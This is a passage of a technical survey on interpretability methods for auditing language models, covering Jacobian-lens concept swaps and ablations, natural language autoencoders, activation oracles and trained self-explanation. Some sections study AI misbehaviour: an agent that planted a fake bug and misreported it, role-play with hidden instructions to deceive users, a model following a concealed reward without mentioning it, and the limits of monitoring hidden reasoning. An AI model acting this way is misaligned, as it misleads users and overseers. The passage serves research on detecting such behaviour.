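The objection is strongest when the model only has to report a word. In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the replacement word reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of these trials. This nearly follows from the definition, since the lens picks the "rugby" direction for its tendency to make the model say "rugby".

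The definition predicts only that the "ant" direction should make the model more likely to say "ant", but in the spider experiment the model said "6". The "ant" direction might contain some of the "6" direction. If texts consistently associate ants with the number six, averaging would keep that association. The swap would then supply the answer directly, without the model having to recall anything about ants.

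To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself, such as replacing "8" with "6", at different depths. If swapping in "ant" worked only because "ant" partly encoded "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. So in part of the network, changing the animal redirects the answer more effectively than changing the number, which makes sense if the model has not yet computed the number.

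Nanda considers a subtler alternative to the two-step account, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city and reach "Paris" without first identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. He considers this alternative unlikely given the difference in depth, but the two swaps were comparably effective on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen 3.6 27B. The two-step account may therefore hold for only some prompts.

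The comparison of depths also assumes that the lens finds directions for answers as accurately as it finds them for intermediate concepts. If its direction for "6" is inaccurate in earlier layers, swapping the answer would fail there for that reason alone.

An arithmetic example avoids this problem. To complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, 21 first ranked highest in the lens output at about layer 71 on a scale of 100, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked highest only in the last few layers. To change these values without using the lens, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's average activations for two values of an intermediate result and added it at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around layer 71, changing 42 did so at around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only near the end.

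Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 provide a more direct reply to the objection. When the researchers put 63 in place of 42, the model's answer became

63 + 7 = 70.

When they put 63 in place of 21, it became

63 × 2 + 7 = 133.

The effect of the direction for 63 depended on which step remained to be done. If the direction had worked by carrying an answer, it should have pushed the model towards the same answer both times.

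### Splitting a representation in two

These results show that the words take part in the computation, but not how much they matter compared with the rest of the activation. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. Each probe is a direction that represents the concept regardless of how a prompt implies it. For China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

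They then split each probe into the closest match they could build from 25 J-lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. They swapped concepts along each part on 90 two-step prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match the replacement |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
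| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens readings clamped | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder while holding the J-lens readings for the original concept at their usual values. This stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so that effect had also depended largely on the J-space.

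The same method showed a larger gap between the J-space part and the remainder when the model only had to name what it was thinking of. Swapping the J-space part brought the replacement into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder and 0% under a clamp.

The split partly answers the circularity objection. The researchers built the probes from the model's activations alone, without measuring any effect on the output, so the part with most of the variance could also have had most of the effect. But they still used the lens to divide the probes, which put directions with strong average effects on output into one part and made some imbalance likely. The clamp may also have blocked more than the concept itself. Clamping the same number of directions for an unrelated concept would show whether this matters.

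The definition of the lens can't explain why "ant" produces "6", so the objection does not undermine the claim that the recovered words take part in reasoning. It still casts some doubt on the further claim that this kind of reasoning passes almost entirely through the J-space. The first claim is enough for an auditor to explain a particular answer, but concluding from a missing word that the model did not reason about something also requires the second.

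### One swap for many questions

If "France" is a general-purpose internal variable, replacing it with "China" should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time.

They extended this to four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four types of question and twelve ordered pairs of concepts to swap, which made 192 trials. The intended answer became the top output in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave its original answer, though the intended one often appeared lower in its ranking of possible outputs.

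The average combines categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries and none of 48 for number words. Months had the second-highest success rate, and animal swaps rarely worked.

The researchers could often predict whether a swap would work by measuring how closely the activations in an unmodified run pointed along the original concept's J-lens direction. The swap usually worked when the match was strong, as for countries, and usually failed when it was weak, as for number words. An auditor can make the same measurement before an intervention. If the concept was barely present along its J-lens direction, a failed swap is little evidence of whether the concept mattered.

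It's unclear why number words do so badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers. The arithmetic example is consistent with either explanation. Swapping 21 or 42, which the model had computed, changed its answer. Swapping 4 or 17, which it had read in the prompt, had essentially no effect, and swapping 7 had only a partial effect.

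### Readable words that do nothing

A word can be clearly readable in the lens and still play no part in what the model is doing. The best demonstration uses passages written in a language that the text never names. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task about each passage, and exchanged the language's name for another in the activations at the question. For one Spanish passage, the results were:

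| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with "Spanish" exchanged for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Infer something from the language, such as its word for "hello" or its country's currency before the euro | Hola; peseta | Bonjour; franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

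"Spanish" was readable during all four tasks, and across eight passages, the names of the languages appeared about equally often in each task. But the swap changed the answer on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or infer something from it, and had almost no effect on the other tasks.

The swap was probably strong enough, since it reversed the answers to other questions about the same passages. The inserted French sentence provides a clearer test, because the J-space represented the surrounding passage as French after the swap. A model relying on the J-space should not have treated the sentence as unusual, but the tested model still detected the change.

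The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still draw on the passage itself to continue in Spanish. The experiment therefore shows that "Spanish" had no effect where the researchers changed it, but the word may have had some effect at earlier positions.

Suppose an auditor reads "danger" in the activations of a model that refuses a request. The word may cause the refusal, or it may have no effect on it, as "Spanish" had no effect on how the model continued the passage. To find out, the auditor has to swap "danger" for another word in the activations and check whether the refusal changes. Asking the model whether the request is dangerous, with and without the swap, isn't enough, because the swap could change that answer without changing the refusal.

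A readable word may also describe something the model is imagining rather than something it has recognised. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose in the lens. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. The same pattern appeared for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

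A word that affects the model's output can have different effects at different layers. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that hint at something without naming it, such as a description of a holiday with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which suggests France. They asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say it in both cases. Ablating it in the earlier workspace layers left the model able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Suppressing another country's direction had a significantly smaller effect. On 63 such prompts, the early representation of the concept seems to have helped the model avoid naming it.

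An auditor who tested only the naming question would have concluded that the early "France" had no effect on the model's answers. Similarly, the word "danger" might be unnecessary for describing a request but necessary for refusing it, so an auditor has to test the specific behaviour being audited.

### Computation without a readable word

A model can also use information that never appears in the lens. To continue a text with line breaks at a regular width, a model has to keep track of how many characters are in each line. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model given such passages broke its lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it read one of these passages.

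They then asked the model directly about the same passage. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered just "F", but numbers appeared at even more positions. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answers to "65" and "S" but didn't change where the model broke its lines. Results were similar across eleven passages.

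The failed swap on line breaks is weak evidence by itself, because the J-space contained no number words to swap. It matters more that the model did the task correctly without them. The information was available regardless, and the question determined whether it took a form the lens could read.

The lens also showed only part of the computation in the arithmetic example. It showed 21 already computed, with no sign that the model had used 4 to reach it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in earlier work from the same group, a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the answer. An auditor who asks a model to explain its sum may therefore get a description of a method the model did not use.

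This matters more when the hidden computation is harmful. A model that has learned a bad habit thoroughly enough may carry it out the way it handles line breaks, with no word for the habit in the J-space. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, which the absence of a suspicious word can't rule out.

### Removing the most active words

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the ten words the model was most likely to say next, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

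Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero but harmed ordinary text prediction much less. The model remained fluent, though it often made generic predictions when a good one depended on an unstated inference, such as a botanist's nationality.

The researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Twelve of them divided clearly:

| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | Reduced to well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
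|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open-ended trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Two-step factual questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two used the same school mathematics problems. The ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps don't have to be held in the J-space, so an auditor may need to examine both the written working and the J-space.

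Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as one between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. This fits several tasks, but multiple-choice and trivia questions both require a model to recall facts, and the ablation reduced performance only on trivia. Most of the unaffected tasks let the model choose or copy an answer, while the affected tasks require it to produce one. The ablation also has more opportunities to do damage in longer outputs such as sonnets.

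The researchers can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, so an auditor has to test each behaviour separately. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever works without the J-space, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses it would be true by definition.

In a related experiment, the researchers disrupted the J-space without editing any J-lens directions. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to later ones. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that most selectively passed on J-lens directions. This changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

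The effect on reports was much larger. The researchers added a concept such as "lightning" to the model's activations while it read the user's message, and then asked whether it had noticed an implanted thought. Switching off these heads reduced the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. These heads evidently help make a concept available for the model to report later, though the researchers again used the lens to select them.

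### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if asked should also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection in reply, guided by principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the same reflection without them. Training rewarded only the words of the reflection, not how the model carried out the task. During the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect,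 and it wrote no reflections.

One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and planted one in the code. The model had to write a progress summary, and scores ran from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Scores ran from 0 for refusing and telling the user to 1 for promoting the hidden aim.

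After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model answered. The researchers ablated the directions for these words in both the original and the trained model.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Original model | Original model, words ablated | Trained model | Trained model, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs (176 words ablated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
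| Hidden instructions (63 words ablated) | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the test with planted bugs, ablation reduced the trained model's improvement over the original model from 0.18 to 0.03, while the original model's score stayed the same. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through the words it had added.

In the test with hidden instructions, ablating the words left most of the trained model's advantage intact. It was 0.33 better than the original model before ablation and 0.25 better after. Ablation raised the trained model's score (lower is better) by 0.18, more than half of the original improvement. But it also raised the original model's score by 0.10, so much of the rise may have nothing to do with training.

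The result on planted bugs is also in some doubt, because the ablated words were more active in the trained model, so removing them disturbed that model more. Ablating equally active words unrelated to ethics would show whether the disturbance alone could reduce honesty. Ablation may also have made it harder for the model to write words such as "honestly", and so to phrase an admission.

Nanda raises a similar concern about an experiment on blackmail, in which researchers suppressed words related to testing. When a model writes a long answer, suppressing a word can change the early text, which can then change everything after it. The effect looks like a change in silent reasoning even if it started as a change in wording. Single-token answers, like those about spiders and ants, avoid most of this problem.

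Nanda thinks reflection training is impressive but provides little evidence for the broader theory, because other theories of how language models work could also have suggested it. This seems right, but the ablation supports the narrower conclusion that particular words helped cause a particular change in behaviour.

### Replications on open models

The original experiments used Claude models, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated many of them on Qwen3.6-27B, the model Nanda used.

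| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps across sixteen types of question | 40% | 42% |
| Swaps on two-step questions | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swapped-in item reaches the top five when the model names its choice | 59–88% | 69% |
| Model reports a concept that researchers added to its activations | Most trials | No success |

The swaps on reasoning replicated well. Qwen answered only 63% of the two-step questions correctly without intervention, so some of its failed swaps may be due to missing knowledge. The ability to report an added concept did not replicate in Qwen, where even the most successful concept reached only rank 173 among the possible outputs.

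Wang and Reid replicated the language experiment only in part. In Qwen, the name of a passage's language was readable when the question made it relevant and absent when it was incidental. Qwen, like Claude, therefore seems to process the information differently depending on the task. But in Claude, "Spanish" was readable even when the model didn't use it, and Wang and Reid didn't reproduce that result.

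The ablations support a limited causal role for the recovered words. Removing the direction for the concept a question was about left 72% of Qwen's correct answers unchanged, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all of them unchanged. Removing the ten J-lens directions that best matched each activation left 64% unchanged, compared with 97% for ten random words. Either most of Qwen's correct answers did not depend on the removed words, or other parts of the network compensated for their removal.

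Such compensation can mislead an auditor. Another of their models, Ouro-2.6B, passes each text through the same 48 layers four times. Removing a single concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 correct answers intact, which would normally suggest that the model wasn't using the concept. But removing ten directions during the same pass left only 6 answers correct. Wang and Reid conclude that later passes can rebuild one missing concept from the rest of the activation, but not ten. Swaps in Ouro also worked best when they maintained them through all the remaining passes, succeeding in 38% of trials compared with 21% for the second pass alone.

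Nanda and two junior researchers also tested the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", which the lens shows when Qwen reads ambiguous sentences. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context. They call this result preliminary because strong steering may simply have disrupted the model.

Wang and Reid also argue that the lens can't tell whether a concept is absent or the model holds it but isn't using it. When they asked their models to bring a concept to mind, that concept became no more readable than unrelated ones. They say this is because the lens is built to measure effects on output, so it must miss anything that isn't affecting the output at the time.

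The lens is an average computed beforehand on other texts, and it doesn't change with the current prompt. A concept that isn't affecting the current output will therefore still appear if the model stores it along a direction that usually leads to the word. For example, "Spanish" appeared while a Claude model continued a passage without relying on that concept, and "orange" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits. The lens alone can't show whether Wang and Reid's models failed to activate the concept or stored it in a form the lens can't read.

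## Translating internal states into sentences

A sentence can distinguish a refusal prompted by danger from one prompted by signs of a test, which a list of single words can't do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short passages of ordinary text. Auditors can read these passages without special training, but they can't tell whether a passage is true from how well it reads.

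### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), that form is text. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study (the target). The activation verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the activation reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the second step is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. They can instead measure how close the reconstructed activation is to the original.

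The verbaliser starts from a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A language model normally converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before the first layer. At one marked place in the prompt, the researchers replace this list with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which receives only this text, keeps the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. A final learned calculation converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

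Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖² over activations h and descriptions z.

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is a description that the verbaliser wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The expression ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the squared distance between the two. To report the result on a common scale, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

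FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the NLA does no better than guessing the average every time.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. A question about a lethal dose produces (1, 0), and a question that looks like a test produces (0, 1). The NLA reconstructs them as (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7), so each squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1. Guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), would give a squared error of 0.5 for each activation. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

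The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its estimates closer to the original activations. The verbaliser produces words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It tries several descriptions and becomes more likely to produce those that receive a high reward. For the activation (1, 0), it might write "a question about a lethal dose", which the reconstructor turns into (0.7, 0.1), and "a question about travel", which becomes (0.4, 0.2). The squared errors are 0.1 and 0.4. The reward is the negative of the error, so training favours the first description.

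Unmodified copies of the target wrote nonsense when given activations in place of tokens, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with a penalty for drifting from the initial writing style to help keep the descriptions readable. The verbaliser learns its vocabulary from another model's guesses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduce unknown biases.

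The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description can take about 500 tokens, so describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### A worked reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the line break. The model went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of that activation included these claims:

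| Claim in the description | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|
| The text is a humorous poem or limerick | Roughly right |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | False |
| It contains a line about painting in a white jacket | False |
| The next line will probably be about a rabbit | The prompt can't settle this |

The false claims are confabulations, fluent statements that the activation doesn't support. Anyone can catch them by checking the prompt. The claim about the rabbit is more interesting because the word "rabbit" hadn't appeared yet, but confirming that the model was planning to use it takes an experiment.

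### What reconstruction rewards

A description can produce a good reconstruction and still give the wrong cause of the model's behavior. Suppose an activation of (0.8, 0.6) represents both danger and a test. Two possible descriptions are "the model detects a test but refuses because of the danger" and "the model detects the danger but refuses because of the test". Both mention the same concepts, so the reconstructor might turn both into (0.8, 0.5). They would then receive the same reward, although at most one is true.

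Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument more generally. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what the activation does. Reconstruction requires only identification. A characterising clause may still affect the reconstruction score, but only by moving the reconstructed activation closer to or further from the original. A false clause therefore scores as well as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction.

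Quoting the prompt would also help reconstruction without explaining anything. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. An NLA that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. An FVE in that range therefore doesn't guarantee that a description contains much beyond the input.

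The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code, in which word choices carry information that human readers would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence that reconstruction depended mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text, at least with the amount of training they used.

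More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several of the NLAs' abilities over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All of these abilities improved in the first 100 rounds, but the NLAs then became worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming plausible methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that details useful for reconstruction displaced those useful for auditing.

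### How often the descriptions are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well in all five settings, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that reading activations was necessary.

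To study confabulation, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from its descriptions and judge them against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. They therefore read descriptions mainly for recurring themes.

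False claims stayed about equally common throughout training. This is somewhat surprising, because removing a single true claim increased reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Removing a false but relevant claim also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one, though both patterns were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that the ordering reflects how close each claim is to the subject of the text, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. Whether or not they are right, reconstruction error is a weak check on whether any particular sentence is true.

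Rewarding accuracy directly works better. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description's claims against the text and sampled continuations of it. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But when the researchers used the same scoring throughout training, the descriptions had fewer errors largely because they became vague.

All these checks concern claims about the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's scoring, claims about the model's inner state did not affect the score, because the judge could not verify them. An auditor who wants to know why a model refused needs these claims. A low error rate on claims about the text would be some reassurance about the verbaliser, but the verbaliser could still be wrong much more often about motives.

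### Putting an edited description back into the model

The reconstructor lets researchers turn a change of wording into a change of activation. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

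Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the activation. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. In Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". An edit can therefore fail because the NLA was trained at the wrong layer, even if the description is accurate.

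The couplet experiment does not show whether the edit changed a plan or only made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with code that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting direction at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit changed only words about reward, so it could not have worked just by making a word in the answer more likely.

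Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added direction works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the model would respond to the edit whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The weaker reading seems safer, particularly because the model's behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

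### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's output may omit what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle instead answers specific questions, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as a single model, adapted from the one under study, that receives activations in its prompt along with a question. Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they know. For instance, if a chatbot was instructed to discuss quantum mechanics, they can take activations from the later conversation and ask the oracle what the topic is.

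The disadvantage is that the oracle can guess an answer from the question. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activation much. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording the questions also shifted evaluation scores by up to 10%.

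The same researchers converted NLA verbalisers into oracles by training them on questions and answers. These oracles did better than ones that had not first been trained to turn activations into text. But first training the model to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before the activation, which takes less compute, often worked about as well. This suggests that much of an oracle's success on such tests comes from recovering the input.

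### Training a model to explain itself

A model can also learn to describe its own computations from the results of experiments on them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three tasks:

- **Describing features:** The model receives a direction from inside the target and describes the inputs that activate it. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, and their reference descriptions come from an automated procedure.
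- **Predicting activation changes:** Researchers replace activations from "Paris is the capital of" with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The model predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint:** The target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A". The model predicts what the target would answer without it.

Each task pairs a question q with a recorded explanation E, and training minimises the average of −log p(E | q), where p(E | q) is the probability that the model answers q with E. On the last two tasks, E describes the result of an intervention, so a correct sentence has to match a causal effect, whereas an NLA's sentence only has to help rebuild an activation.

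To test whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, the researchers also trained other models to explain the same target. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Target explains itself | Different model explains it | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Predicting activation changes in Qwen3-8B, exact matches | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
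| Predicting the effect of a hint on Qwen3-8B, exact matches | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

Models also needed less data to explain themselves. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores on the description task, while Qwen reached 24–66% of its final scores, which were lower. This could save a lot of work in producing reference descriptions.

Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, but on the description task, similar models may share the advantage. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, slightly above the target. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 at first, but 74.1 after the researchers prepared a conversion between the two models' activations. A similar internal format seems to matter at least as much as being the same model. Format can't explain the result with hints, because the explaining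 model reads only text there, but a copy of the target probably begins with the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes.

*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage on a related task, predicting how edits to varied prompts would change a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, and each model did as well when it learned to predict the other as when it learned to predict itself. Any access models have to their own workings may therefore depend on the task.

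### Whose knowledge is it?

The main criticism of activation readers is that they may recover the input text and then answer from their own knowledge. Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and a reader correctly answers "the dollar" when asked about the country's currency. The target may have represented the dollar, or the reader may have found only "United States" in the activation and supplied the dollar itself.

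Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. The researchers compared both with a model that received only the original text and the question. Across six common tests of factual relations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, the average accuracies were:

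| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading activations gave no overall advantage, so a high score on these tests is not evidence that a reader reveals anything about the target model beyond its input. The researchers also trained a separate model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then had a language model answer the questions using only the recovered text. With activations from every position, this method roughly matched LIT on most of the tests. A reader could therefore score well by reconstructing the prompt and answering the question from that text.

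To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, Millicent Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, details such as country and favourite food fitted stereotypes about the person's name. LIT identified the country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only model. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When they replaced the countries, foods and other details with invented ones, its accuracy was zero for every detail. Readers of the shuffled target also gave answers that matched the original, stereotypical details more often than the details the target had learned.

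The researchers then did the reverse, training the reader, but not the target, on the invented world. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but LIT answered correctly in 12–45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each detail had at most ten possible values. Even so, the invented values could only have come from the reader.

This is strong evidence that a reader can attribute its own knowledge to a target. The failure to report the target's invented facts is less conclusive, because a model that has learned a fact doesn't necessarily represent it in every activation. In a follow-up where both models had learned about the invented world, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged about 25%, about the same as LIT, so the activations may have contained little information for either method to find.

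The study did not test NLAs. Their training differs in a relevant way because it rewards descriptions that capture the particular activation. An NLA's verbaliser also starts as a copy of the target model, so the two share most of their knowledge. This makes obvious mismatches less likely, but it makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge a description contains.

Bazzani and Mossing supply a better control for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog post's author, the period of an old book or the native language of an English essay's writer. Qwen received either the document or only NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading that document. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document. The descriptions evidently contained something that Qwen could not report from the text.

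That doesn't show whether Qwen or the verbaliser made the inference. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the documents. The verbaliser may have recovered those clues and drawn the conclusion itself, rather than reading one that Qwen had already drawn. Its initial training on summaries by a stronger Claude model could have helped it draw that conclusion.

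### Hidden steps and influences

Auditors especially want to see reasoning that a model never writes down. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, then used a verbaliser to describe the activation just before the answer. A judge checked whether any of five descriptions named a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula", and some did. The judge saw the problem, the given answer and the correct answer, but checked only whether the technique was plausible. The verbaliser could therefore have recovered the problem from the activation and inferred a suitable technique from it, even if the model never used that technique.

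Their test of misleading hints has a firmer standard. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If it answered wrongly, the researchers removed the hint and asked again. The hint had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge then used the NLA's description to try to tell the two cases apart. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA clearly helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

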